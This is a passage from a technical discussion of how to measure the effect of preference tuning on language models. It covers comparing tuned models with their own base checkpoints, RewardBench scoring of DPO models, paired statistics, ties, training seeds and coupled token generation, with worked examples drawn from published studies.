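| Tuned model | Compared with | Odds of B in the comparison model | Odds of B after tuning | Apparent effect on the odds |
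|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | Its own base | 0.25 | 0.5 | Doubled |
| Model 2 | Its own base | 4 | 8 | Doubled |
| Model 1 | Model 2's base | 4 | 0.5 | Cut to an eighth |
| Model 2 | Model 1's base | 0.25 | 8 | Multiplied by 32 |

Only the comparisons with a model's own base recover the doubling. The other two are wrong by a factor of 16, in opposite directions.

Real training does not reach the exact solution for the developer's reward. Every tuned model is still the exact solution for the reward given by its own log ratio, as long as the base model gives a nonzero probability to every answer that the tuned model might write. The ratio therefore shows which answers the tuning made more or less likely, though these may not be the answers that the developer's reward favoured.

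The same reward multiplies the odds of B by the same factor regardless of the base model, but the change in percentage points depends on the base model. In the example, tuning doubled the odds in both models, but it raised the probability of B by 13 points in the first (from 20% to 33%) and by 9 points in the second (from 80% to 89%). Most preference benchmarks report percentages, so the gain depends on the starting probability even for a perfectly matched pair.

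### How RewardBench scores DPO models

The DPO formula contains this log ratio, and RewardBench uses it to score DPO models. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, collected prompts on chat, safety and reasoning, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. A DPO model has no separate reward model to score the two answers, so Lambert and colleagues count a prompt as right if

$$\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} \;>\; \log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}$$

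where π is the DPO model and π_ref is its reference, normally the checkpoint that DPO started from. The matched pair is part of the scoring rule, and the researchers could score a DPO model only when its reference model was available.

The rule measures the direction of change. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −30, and tuning moves these to −38 and −31. The tuned model is still about 1,100 times as likely to write the rejected answer. But the prompt counts as right on RewardBench, because tuning raised the chosen answer by 2 and lowered the rejected one by 1. Li's agreement rate, described earlier, scores each model by its own probabilities, so if the two answers were equally long, this prompt would count as wrong both before and after tuning. A good RewardBench score for a DPO model therefore means that tuning shifted the model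 toward the better answers, but it may still be more likely to write the worse ones.

*RM-Bench* (2024), another test for reward models, shows how much the reference model contributes. It scores DPO models trained on four preference datasets, first with the reference model, Tülu 2 13B, and then without it.

| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Dataset 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the reference | 62.1% | 59.9% | 58.8% | 57.5% |
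| Accuracy without it | 54.4% | 53.6% | 44.6% | 47.8% |

Accuracy fell by 6 to 14 points, and on two datasets it ended below the 50% expected from guessing. Without the reference, the score also reflects how likely each answer was under the starting model, including that model's bias towards short answers. Dividing by the reference removes much of that bias, because the bias affects both models.

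Scoring against a reference model does not make DPO models from different bases score alike. Lambert and colleagues compared several models whose last training stage was DPO on the UltraFeedback data. On the hard chat questions, Zephyr-7B-β, built on Mistral 7B, scored 62.7%. Tülu 2 DPO 7B, built on Llama 2, scored 56.1%, and a Zephyr model built on Gemma scored 49.6%. Their supervised training also differed, so the base models may not explain the whole spread. But models with different inductive biases can learn different rewards from the same data, and the ratio recovers the reward each model learned.

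Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) reused the rule in *Rejected Dialects* for the DPO models among 17 reward models they tested on African American Language. When they translated RewardBench's text into that dialect, accuracy fell by four points on average.

Lineage also matters when developers use a reward model for training. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test with four answers per prompt, usually only one of them correct. Leading models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. Malik and colleagues also used reward models in RLHF and found that results could get much worse when the reward model came from a different lineage than the model being trained. A developer who picks the reward model with the top benchmark score may therefore end up with a worse assistant.

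### Running the comparison

For benchmarks that score written answers, the comparison has four steps.

1. **Choose the checkpoints.** The training settings or the model's documentation should confirm that the tuned model started from the other one, because names can mislead.

2. **Fix the prompts and the decoding.** Decoding is the procedure that turns a model's probabilities into text, and its settings include the maximum length and how much randomness to allow. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li and colleagues gave all four checkpoints the same story openings, cut off after 40%, 60%, 80% or 90% of the story, and drew five continuations from each with identical settings. Another option is greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, so a rerun should produce the same text. Base models often need a different prompt format from chat models, and this adds a difference to the pair.

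3. **Score the same items in the same way.** Both models' answers should go to the same judge or group of voters, in random order and without names. The judge can compare the two answers directly or compare each with an answer from a fixed opponent. A direct comparison is better at cancelling a judge's liking for the family, as the previous section explained.

4. **Analyse the results item by item.** The estimate is the average of the differences on individual prompts.

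For the last step, let s₁ and s₀ be the scores of the tuned model and its starting checkpoint on prompt i. Over N prompts, the estimated effect and its variance are

$$\bar d = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(s_{1,i}-s_{0,i}\big), \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\bar d) = \frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_0^2-2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_0}{N}$$

The two σs measure how much each model's scores vary between prompts, and ρ is the correlation between the two models' scores. Related models tend to succeed and fail on the same prompts, which makes ρ positive and the variance smaller, but only if the researcher pairs the scores by prompt.

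In the earlier example, P beats a fixed opponent on 40% of 1,000 prompts before tuning and on 55% after it. If the researcher treats these results as two separate samples, the 15-point gain has a 95% margin of error of about 4.3 points. The researcher could instead compare the results prompt by prompt. If tuning turned a loss into a win on 20% of the prompts and a win into a loss on 5%, with no change on the rest, the margin for the same gain falls to about 3.0 points. Separate samples would need more than twice as many prompts to reach that margin.

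Several answers to the same prompt are not independent items. Li and colleagues had 20 continuations of each story from every checkpoint (five at each of four cut points), so they gave each story its own baseline in their statistical model. Treating the 20 as separate stories would understate the margins of error.

### Ties and the number of prompts

When a judge or voter compares two related models directly, many comparisons may end in a tie because tuning barely changed the answer. The penalty for drifting from the starting model makes such near-identical answers more likely.

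The evidence on this is old and indirect. Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Which Prompts Make The Difference?*, asked people to compare two sizes of Flan-T5, two sizes of Dolly 2, and two pairs of models from different families. Models from the same family tied more often. The researchers suggest that such models generalise similarly because they share base models, tuning data and training methods. The gaps between ratings calculated from the votes were also smaller within families (65 and 6 points) than between them (163 and 227), although ties themselves pull such ratings together.

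Part of the difference comes from how the researchers counted ties. Up to ten people judged each comparison, and the researchers called it a tie if the average votes for the two models were close enough. The threshold was 0.2 within families and 0.1 between them, so the same votes produce more ties within families. Their "families" also contain different sizes of a model, and none of their pairs consists of a tuned model and its parent. Such a pair could tie more often, if the tuning was light, or much less often. A chat assistant would probably not tie much with a base model that continues the question instead of answering it.

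Ties increase the number of prompts a study needs because they don't show which model people prefer. Suppose 55% of voters who have a preference favour the tuned model. A study needs about 783 votes that aren't ties for an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. The number of prompts it needs is 783 divided by the share of comparisons that don't end in a tie.

| | 20% ties | 60% ties |
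|---|---|---|
| Decisive votes from 1,000 prompts | 800 | 400 |
| Prompts needed for 783 decisive votes | 979 | 1,958 |

At a 60% tie rate, the study needs twice as many prompts as at 20%, but the extra prompts are usually worthwhile because comparing a tuned model with the model it came from avoids confounding.

The doubling assumes that the decisive votes split 55 to 45 at both tie rates. A researcher may instead want to measure the gap between wins and losses as a share of all prompts. Suppose this gap is 10 points and there are 1,000 prompts. With 20% ties, the tuned model wins 45% and loses 35%, and the margin of error is about 5.5 points. With 60% ties, it wins 25% and loses 15%, and the margin of error falls to about 3.9 points. More ties reduce the margin of error here because each tie counts as a difference of zero. Ties should therefore stay in the data when the question is how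 much tuning changed people's overall experience.

Boubdir and colleagues tried to reduce the number of votes needed by starting with the prompts on which the two models' probabilities differed most. Among the top fifth of prompts, this cut ties by about 55% for the Flan-T5 pair and 22% for the Dolly pair, compared with a random order. They warn that the method can over-represent some kinds of prompt. For a matched pair, this would inflate the estimated effect if tuning changed responses to the selected prompts more than responses to the rest. The method can help show which model is better, but a random sample is safer for measuring how much better it is.

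### Which earlier checkpoint to use

A model trained in several stages has several ancestors, and comparing it with each gives a different result. In the AlpacaEval 2 scores given earlier, the final Olmo 3 7B Instruct model (40.9) is above its SFT checkpoint (21.8) but below its DPO checkpoint (43.3).

| Comparison | Stages it covers | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| DPO checkpoint and SFT checkpoint | DPO | +21.5 |
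| Final model and DPO checkpoint | Reinforcement learning | −2.4 |
| Final model and SFT checkpoint | DPO and reinforcement learning | +19.1 |

The first row shows the effect of preference tuning alone. The third row slightly understates that effect because it includes the later reinforcement learning. A comparison with Olmo 3 Base would also include two rounds of SFT.

Comparing a chat model with its base model is the right choice for measuring the overall effect of post-training. It is also often the only choice, because many developers publish no checkpoints between the two. In that case, the researcher should attribute the difference to post-training as a whole, not to preference tuning.

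Naming the lineage without the checkpoint is not enough either. Malik and colleagues found that reward models trained from different post-trained checkpoints varied in their abilities, even within a single lineage.

Some studies compare two ways of tuning, and then both should start from the same checkpoint. If S₀ is the starting score, and the two tuned versions score S_a and S_b, the difference between their effects is

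$$(S_a - S_0) - (S_b - S_0) = S_a - S_b$$

The starting score cancels, so the researcher doesn't need to measure it. This is the one case in which the final scores are enough.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 tuned with RLHF. The paper compared it with versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN and on T0, two public collections of language tasks turned into instructions. People preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of both other models. All three models started from GPT-3, so pretraining can't explain the result. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preference tuning, because InstructGPT also had supervised training on different prompts and example answers. The paper's comparison of InstructGPT with its own supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model comes closer to doing that.

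The first two Zephyr models, Zephyr-7B-α and Zephyr-7B-β, are more closely matched. According to Lambert and colleagues, they differ only in how their developers filtered the preference data. On RewardBench, α scored 74.3% on safety and 91.6% on ordinary chat, while β scored 61.0% and 95.3%. The change in filtering thus lowered the safety score by 13 points, a difference that someone comparing β with an unrelated model could easily have attributed to the base model.

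### What changes at each stage

Several studies have followed models through post-training and show how much the choice of ancestor matters. They measure particular behaviours rather than agreement with human preferences, but they use the design a preference benchmark would need.

*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* tests the base, SFT, DPO and final checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B. The researchers first asked multiple-choice questions without any misleading cue and kept those the model answered correctly. They then added a cue, such as a user's wrong suggestion, a false earlier answer attributed to the assistant, or worked examples with wrong labels. The base model switched to the wrong answer suggested by the cue in 5.3% of cases, and the SFT model did so in 57.7%. No later stage changed the rate as much.

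The model's internal activity fits this timing. The researchers looked for a direction in the activations that separates giving in from resisting. They scored it by the chance that it ranks a random case of giving in above a random case of resisting, where 0.5 is guessing. The score was 0.755 after SFT and 0.759 in the final model, and the SFT directions closely resembled the final ones. The SFT checkpoint shows that most of the change came before preference tuning, at least in this one lineage. Without that checkpoint, comparing the final OLMo 2 with its base model would seem to support the common view that preference tuning causes sycophancy.

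In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained the models themselves, which let them change one part of the training at a time. They started from four base models (two sizes each of Llama 3 and Qwen3), applied SFT with one of two datasets, and then applied PPO, DPO or SimPO, a relative of DPO that uses no reference model. At each checkpoint, the model wrote five answers to each of 550 questions, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", which covered 11 topics. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic. The researchers measured drift as the change in the average of these probabilities between two checkpoints.

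SFT shifted the models' answers early in training, often by a large amount. SFT on WildChat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot, raised the smaller Llama model's probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38 within the first 9% of training. SFT on Alpaca, a synthetic instruction dataset, raised that probability by only 0.01 but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15.

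Preference tuning on two standard datasets then had less effect. Bhatia and colleagues describe it as causing "minimal to no value drift", which fits some of their results but is too strong for others. In the runs they tabulate, which cover three topics, DPO changed no probability by more than 0.13, but SimPO raised support on climate change by 0.27 and PPO raised it by 0.20.

The researchers suspected that the chosen and rejected answers in standard datasets are too alike in their opinions to teach a model anything about values, so they built 9,453 pairs in which one answer supports a position and the other opposes it. When the supportive answers were preferred, DPO raised the smaller Llama model's support on immigration by 0.53, SimPO raised it by 0.15, and PPO left it unchanged. When they reversed the labels, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposition, which had been an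 unlikely answer after SFT. They attribute PPO's small effect to its penalty for drifting from the starting model, and a weaker penalty did allow larger changes.

A matched pair estimates the effect of only one training run. In these results, the same preference data had effects of 0.53, 0.15 and zero on the same starting checkpoint, depending on the algorithm. A researcher who generalized from the PPO pair alone would have been wrong about preference tuning as a whole.

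In *Narrative Flattening*, preference tuning played a larger part. Li and colleagues compared the continuations written by their four OLMo checkpoints with the original endings of 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*, and with two smaller sets of amateur stories. The last checkpoint follows reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. These are the results for *The New Yorker*:

| | Human | Base | SFT | DPO | Final |
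|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of topic changes | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Distance from human style | – | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Variety of style between stories (human = 1) | 1.00 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

The first row is the standard deviation of the jumps in meaning from one sentence to the next, divided by their average size. It is high when a story dwells on one subject and then changes abruptly. The base model's continuations were a little more even than the human ones, and SFT and DPO each made them more even. The distance from human style grew by 0.28 between the base model and the DPO checkpoint, and DPO accounts for 0.12 of that. The 0.12 is a cleaner estimate of the effect of training than the remaining 0.16, because the SFT and DPO checkpoints received their prompts in the same format. The base model received the raw story text, so the step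 from base to SFT mixes the effects of training and format.

Li and colleagues also compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B. In all three, the tuned version wrote fewer sentences expressing conflict, surprise or curiosity. This supports the direction of the effect but can't show which training stage caused it.

A matched pair shows how far post-training moved a model, but telling whether it moved closer to people also requires a comparison with human writing. About 47% of the OLMo base model's sentences expressed conflict, compared with about 20% in the human endings and 7.5% in the final model's continuations. Li and colleagues write that post-training left the model further from human writing on each of their measures of emotion. Their figures for conflict contradict this, since the base model was 27 points above the human rate and the final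 model is 12.5 points below it.

The Triangulated Preference Shift score builds the human reference into the measure. Ming, Hernandez and Juzek (2026), in *Isolating LLM Lexical Bias*, designed it to find words that chat models overuse because of their post-training. For a word w, let H, B and I be the shares of short text samples containing it in human writing, in the base model's output and in the instruction-tuned model's output. The score is

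$$\mathrm{TPS}(w) = \min\{\,I-H,\; I-B\,\} - \max\{\,0,\; B-H\,\}$$

The first part is large only if the tuned model uses the word more than both people and the base model do. The second part subtracts any overuse that the base model already had. Suppose two words each appear in 2% of human samples and 8% of the tuned model's samples, but the base model uses the first in 3% of its samples and the second in 7%. The first word scores min(6, 5) − 1 = 4 and the second scores min(6, 1) − 5 = −4. Comparing the tuned model only with people would give 6 points of overuse for both words, even though 5 of the second word's 6 points were already present in the base model.

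The researchers gave six base models and their tuned versions the first halves of 42,000 medical abstracts and compared the continuations with the real second halves. "Furthermore", "additionally" and "crucial" were among the highest-scoring words. The researchers then combined the scores into one figure per model and divided the tuned model's figure by the base model's. The ratio was above 1 in every family, from 1.19 for Llama 3.1 to 1.73 for Falcon 3. A companion paper, *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts* (Juzek, Ming and Hernandez, 2026), reports that the results hold on further data.

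Despite its name, the score covers all training after pretraining, which Ming and colleagues call "preference learning". They state that it can't separate instruction tuning from preference optimisation. One of their six families, OLMo 2, has public SFT and DPO checkpoints. Replacing the base model with the SFT checkpoint in the formula would isolate preference optimisation, at least for that family.

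### Two sizes of a model, and a model trained on another's answers

Whether two models are related depends on their weights. The comparison model is an ancestor of the tuned model if the developer could have produced it by stopping the tuned model's training earlier. An ancestor shows what the tuned model would have been without the later stages of training.

Two models of different sizes that share a brand name usually fail this test. For example, stopping the training of Olmo 3 32B early would never produce Olmo 3 7B. In Li's runs, the untuned 7B and tuned 3B Qwen2.5 models had almost the same agreement rates, so someone who treated them as a matched pair would have concluded that tuning did nothing.

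The better design uses a matched pair at each size and compares the gains. Lambert and colleagues report results that give a reason not to assume the gains will be equal. For Tülu 2 models tuned with DPO on Llama 2, RewardBench scores rose steadily with size, from 71.7 to 73.4 to 76.1. For three sizes of Qwen1.5 chat model, they rose from 68.7 to 69.8, then fell to 68.2.

Distillation, in which a model learns from another model's answers, is harder to classify because the two can behave alike. The WildChat conversations in *Value Drifts* came from GPT-3.5, which often avoided taking sides, and Bhatia and colleagues suggest that this is why models trained on them became more neutral. A Llama model trained on these conversations picks up some of GPT-3.5's manner, but it started from Meta's weights. The two models were pretrained differently, and GPT-3.5 is not an earlier checkpoint of the Llama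 model. The right comparison is with the Llama checkpoint from before this training, and the measured effect then includes the influence of GPT-3.5's answers.

Distillation can also affect the base model, which may explain why Qwen2.5-7B was the exception in the sycophancy study. Its base model gave in to misleading cues about 5,580 times and its chat version about 3,680 times, whereas the other four base models did so less than 4% as often as their chat versions. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* offers a possible explanation, which the researchers could not test. Alibaba used earlier Qwen chat models to filter the pretraining data for Qwen2.5 and to write some of it, so the base model may have learned an assistant's habits before its own post-training began.

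Qwen2.5-7B is still the right baseline for measuring the effect of its later training, and the comparison shows that this training made the model give in less often. It doesn't show that assistant training in general reduces sycophancy, because the base model can't be assumed to be free of such training.

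## What can still differ within a matched pair

A matched pair should differ only in preference tuning. In practice, the released checkpoints may differ in other parts of their training, the test may suit one of them better, and chance affects both. Each problem has at least a partial remedy, but some remedies can be applied only by the developer.

### Extra training and undisclosed data

Tuning does not always start from the model with the obvious name. InternLM2 has two untuned 7B versions, internlm2-base-7b and internlm2-7b. When Liu and colleagues compiled the lineages for *Coopshift*, they found in the SFT model's documentation that its training started from internlm2-base-7b. Because internlm2-7b had additional pretraining that the SFT model never received, comparing the two would mix the effects of that pretraining and of tuning.

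Reading the documentation does not always solve the problem. The documentation for SmolLM2's SFT checkpoint lists a parent model with an 8,000-token context (the amount of text a model can handle at once). Liu and colleagues instead used the published 1.7B base model, which may not be identical to that parent.

How much an outsider can check depends on what the developer released. Olmo 3 is fully open, while Qwen3 8B is open-weight, which means Alibaba released the weights but not the training data. The table combines Ettinger and colleagues' account of the Olmo release with the list of public checkpoints in *Represented but misread* (2026).

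| | Olmo 3 7B Instruct | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Public | Public |
| Checkpoints between base and final model | Public | Not public |
| Pretraining and midtraining data | Public | Not public |
| Post-training data | Public | Not public |

A researcher using Olmo 3 can search the pretraining data for chat transcripts or a benchmark's questions, and can measure each training stage's effect separately. With Qwen3 8B, they can measure only the total effect of post-training, and can't rule out that the base model learned from a chat model's answers, as the Qwen2.5-7B base model may have. This uncertainty is common with recent base models. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) uses OpenAI's older davinci-002 as a relatively clean example, because the training data of newer base models such as Llama and Mistral may include other models' outputs.

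Released checkpoints can show that a model's behavior changed during a training stage, but open data also let researchers test which part of the data contributed most. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that Olmo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during DPO. The researchers then trained the SFT checkpoint separately on the two main parts of the preference data, using 125,000 pairs from each. Training on pairs that contrast a large Qwen3 model's answers with a tiny one's led to a higher rate than training on pairs judged by a GPT model.

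For an open-weight model, the best remedy is to redo the tuning. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) studied how extra documents in midtraining change a model's beliefs. It started two models from Qwen3-14B Base, gave the extra documents to only one, and then put both through the same instruction tuning on 200,000 examples. The control model received more ordinary web text, so both had the same total amount of midtraining. The paper did not use Alibaba's post-trained Qwen3-14B because the researchers could not have replicated its training. A researcher could isolate preference tuning in the same way, though the result would describe the researcher's own tuning and not Alibaba's.

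A developer can also replace a model's files without changing its name. *Answering in the User's Variety* therefore recorded a hash for every downloaded checkpoint to identify the exact files.

### Prompts that suit one member

A chat model takes its prompts in a chat template, a fixed layout with markers showing where each turn begins. A base model usually has no template, so researchers must decide how to ask both models the same question. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares Llama-3.1-8B with its instruction-tuned version. The researchers gave the base model plain text to complete, which required rewording the prompts. They then retested the tuned model with the new wording inside its usual template. This removes the difference in wording, but the template could still account for part of any remaining difference between the models.

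Changing the test format can also affect two tuned checkpoints differently. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three base models to answer survey questions as one of two groups would, such as Democrats or Republicans. They varied the first group's share of the training answers from 0% to 100% and measured how far the models' own answers moved, on a scale from 0 to 1. The training data had numbered options. When the test used letters instead, the measured movement shrank by 0.04 to 0.19 for models trained with SFT alone, and by 0.31 to 0.60 for models also trained with DPO or reinforcement learning. The apparent effect of these later stages depends on how the test labels its options.

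Worked examples in the prompt can change which model in a pair scores higher. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, compared eight base models with their instruction-tuned versions on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school maths problems. They tested the models with no worked examples and with eight in the prompt, and counted a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts was right.

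| | No examples: base and tuned | Eight examples: base and tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.7% and 67.9% | 93.0% and 96.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.7% and 67.0% | 96.2% and 97.4% |
| Llama3-70B | 90.8% and 58.2% | 95.4% and 91.5% |
| Llama-3B | 56.7% and 61.9% | 73.9% and 81.3% |

With examples, the tuned model overtook the base model in three of the eight pairs, all of them Qwen3. In four other pairs, the base model still led, but by a much smaller margin. The tuned Llama-3B led both with and without examples, contrary to the researchers' conclusion that base models consistently do better than tuned ones when no examples are given.

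The large gaps in the first column are poor evidence that tuning damages mathematical ability, because Munjal and colleagues tested the two members of each pair differently. They made each of a base model's 20 attempts begin with a different token, but sampled the tuned models' attempts at a temperature of 0.05, so low that most of the 20 would be nearly the same. If a model solves a problem on one in five varied attempts, 20 independent attempts would include a right answer about 99% of the time (1 − 0.8²⁰), whereas 20 identical attempts would include one 20% of the time. The tuned models also had to write their answers in a structured format, while a small language model extracted the base models' answers from ordinary text.

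These differences do not explain why the gap shrank when the prompt included examples. The examples may have shown the tuned models how to present an answer. Presentation did matter on MATH-500, a harder test, where the base version of Qwen3-14B led the tuned version by 10.8 points under one automatic grader and by 0.8 under another.

Researchers should therefore use the same decoding settings for both members and test them in several formats, including one that suits each. If the format changes which member scores higher, they should report every result, since no single format gives the true effect of tuning. Comparing the SFT checkpoint with the preference-tuned model, as *Narrative Flattening* does, avoids most of the problem.

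### Practice at the test's task

One member of a pair may also have been trained more on the kind of task in the test. Tuning data may contain similar questions, which can raise a score without making the model better at anything else. Training data from before tuning can also distort a comparison. Ettinger and colleagues cite research in which midtraining data contained the test itself, and rewarding a model for the wrong things then improved its score as much as rewarding it for correct answers. Anyone comparing the model before and after reinforcement learning would have credited the reward with knowledge the model already had.

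Train-before-test is a way of equalising practice. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied it to 61 base and instruction-tuned models from six families, none with more than 14 billion parameters, on 24 benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks consist of multiple-choice questions with a known answer. For each one, the researchers

1. fine-tuned every model on the same training questions, going through them five times;
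2. repeated this with three learning rates and kept the checkpoint that did best on a separate set of questions;
3. scored that checkpoint on the test questions.

This produced 1,464 fine-tuned models, one for each combination of model and benchmark. Zhang and colleagues then measured how similarly the benchmarks ranked the models. For the models as released, the average Kendall's τ between two benchmarks was 0.52, which means that about 24% of model pairs changed order from one benchmark to the other. After the shared training, the average τ was 0.76, and about 12% of model pairs changed order. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

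Zhang and colleagues found that the rankings of released models conflicted strongly even within a single family. For the 26 Qwen models, a single underlying factor accounted for 74% of the variation in scores before the shared training and 93% after it.

The rankings on Natural Questions Open, a test of factual questions, include several base models and their tuned versions. As released, the base model Qwen2.5-14B ranked second, but its instruction-tuned version ranked 24th, one place behind the much older Pythia-12B. After both Qwen models had trained on examples from the test, they ranked third and fourth. Most of the original gap therefore came from how ready each model was for this test rather than from what it could learn to do.

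Shared fine-tuning may make models artificially alike. Zhang and colleagues tested this using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. Among base models, those with lower perplexity before the fine-tuning also tended to rank higher on the benchmarks afterward, with an average τ of 0.78. This suggests that the new rankings reflect differences the models already had. The evidence is weaker for instruction-tuned models, where the average τ was 0.51.

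A stronger objection is that train-before-test measures a model's potential instead of its performance as released. Most people who use a chatbot never fine-tune it, so they care about its current answers. Zhang and colleagues accept this and recommend their method as a supplement to ordinary testing, mainly for developers choosing a model to adapt. They also note that the method costs more, that many benchmarks have no training questions, and that some commercial providers make fine-tuning difficult.

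For a matched pair, the objection is more serious. Preference tuning may work partly by preparing a model for the situations in the test, and training both members on the test's task could erase that effect. On a benchmark of labelled answer pairs, the shared training would be preference tuning, so the untuned model would receive the treatment under study. Train-before-test is therefore useful for checking whether a gap comes from practice, but a researcher should also report the gap before shared training. If the gap disappears afterward, tuning gave the model an advantage that a little practice could also provide.

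### Chance in training

Training a model twice on the same data does not produce the same model. The seed, a number that fixes the computer's random choices, determines the order of the examples and, with LoRA, the initial values of the added weights. A released pair contains only one tuning run, so the difference between its members includes the effects of that run's random choices.

Testing the models on more prompts does not remove the variation caused by the training seed, and the usual margins of error don't include it. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) varied only the seed and scored the resulting models on the same 1,000 questions. The standard margin of error, which accounts for the choice of questions, was 3.4 points, and the variation between training runs was about twice as large.

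Liu, Xu and colleagues repeated their political training with three seeds on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. Each model's score was the share of answers matching the Democratic majority, out of those that matched either party's majority. After SFT followed by DPO, the standard deviation between seeds ranged from 0.012 to 0.023 across the base models. This was lower than after SFT alone, but some training sequences that included reinforcement learning reached 0.076. At a standard deviation of 0.023, two DPO runs with identical data would differ by more than 0.06 about one time in twenty. A smaller difference between two single runs is therefore weak evidence that one dataset or method works better.

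Overall scores can hide some of this variation. *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning, includes two runs of KTO, a preference-tuning method, from the same SFT checkpoint. Their overall scores were 2.5 points apart, but they scored 35.0% and 41.5% on the 200 questions involving four events.

Repeating the comparison with several seeds helps show whether the choice of seed explains a difference. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to describe its own internal activity in words, using five seeds. The per-seed gain from SFT to DPO in the score for capturing the gist averaged 0.089, with a standard deviation of 0.010. This gives a 95% margin of about 0.012 on the average, so the choice of seed does not explain the gain.

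Smaller differences between methods take more runs to detect. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compares two preference-tuning methods, GAPO and SimPO, on Mistral-Instruct 7B with three seeds each. GAPO's lowest score, 33.89, was higher than SimPO's highest, 33.01. If the methods were equally good, GAPO would still take the top three places by chance one time in twenty, so the result favours GAPO but is not conclusive.

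Outsiders can't rerun a developer's tuning unless the data and settings are public. Released models may also come from luckier runs than average. Ettinger and colleagues ran each post-training stage of Olmo 3 several times with different settings. If a developer does this and releases the best-scoring run, the published pair will tend to show better results than the method usually achieves.

### Chance in generation

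A fixed model can also give different answers to the same prompt, because it normally chooses each token at random according to its probabilities. One common procedure adds a random number u to the log-probability of every possible token v and picks the token with the highest total:

$$\text{next token} = \arg\max_{v}\,\big[\log p(v) + u_v\big]$$

Each model usually samples tokens using its own random numbers. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) propose coupled generation, in which every model uses the same random numbers. Two models with the same probabilities will then produce the same token, so neither can win by chance.

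Suppose a prompt has a good answer and a bad one, and model X gives the good answer 40% of the time and model Z 50%. With separate random numbers, Z wins 30% of comparisons (0.5 × 0.6), X wins 20% (0.4 × 0.5), and the rest are ties. With shared random numbers, Z gives the good answer whenever X does, so Z wins 10% and X never wins. Z leads by 10 points in both cases, but sharing random numbers turns the wins that came from luck into ties.

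With two models, the lead stays the same, so coupling does not change which one is ahead. With three or more, it can. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example with two equally common prompts, where each model's win rate is its average against the other two:

| | Good answers, prompt 1 | Good answers, prompt 2 | Average | Separate win rate | Coupled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40% | 100% | 70.0% | 15.5% (last) | 5.3% (first) |
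| Y | 48% | 90% | 69.0% | 15.7% (second) | 2.3% (last) |
| Z | 50% | 89% | 69.5% | 16.2% (first) | 3.0% (second) |

X gives the most good answers overall but has the lowest win rate when the models use separate random numbers. More votes would not correct this, because these are the exact win rates for an unlimited number of comparisons. A win rate gives no credit for ties, and separate random numbers produce many lucky wins on the first prompt, where the models are unreliable. Z benefits most from these wins. Counting each tie as half a win would put X first under either procedure, since that score depends only on the difference between wins and losses.

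The effect in real models was much milder. Corvelo Benz and colleagues had six Llama models, including compressed copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, answer 500 questions, and GPT-4o judged the answers. With separate random numbers, the original and its 8-bit copy tied for first, with win rates of 38.6% and 38.3%. With coupling, the rates were 36.7% and 35.6%, and the original ranked first alone. Coupling did not reverse the order of any models.

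For a matched pair, the main benefit of coupling is that it reduces the number of samples needed. On a set of computer science questions, it estimated the gap between two sizes of Llama just as accurately with 40% fewer samples. Corvelo Benz and colleagues expect it to help most when models are very similar, such as a lightly tuned model and its parent, though they did not test such a pair. The method also requires the models to share a vocabulary, which matched pairs usually do, unlike most unrelated models.

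### When there is no starting checkpoint

Outsiders cannot form a matched pair for many leading models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish the weights of their main Claude, GPT and Gemini models, before or after tuning. Some open-weight models, such as Qwen3 32B and Microsoft's Phi-4, also lack a public base. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Microsoft withheld Phi-4's base model because of safety concerns, so the paper's comparison of tuned models with their bases had to leave Phi-4 out.

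Size alone does not explain the problem, because Munjal and colleagues were able to test the base versions of DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi-K2, which has about a trillion parameters.

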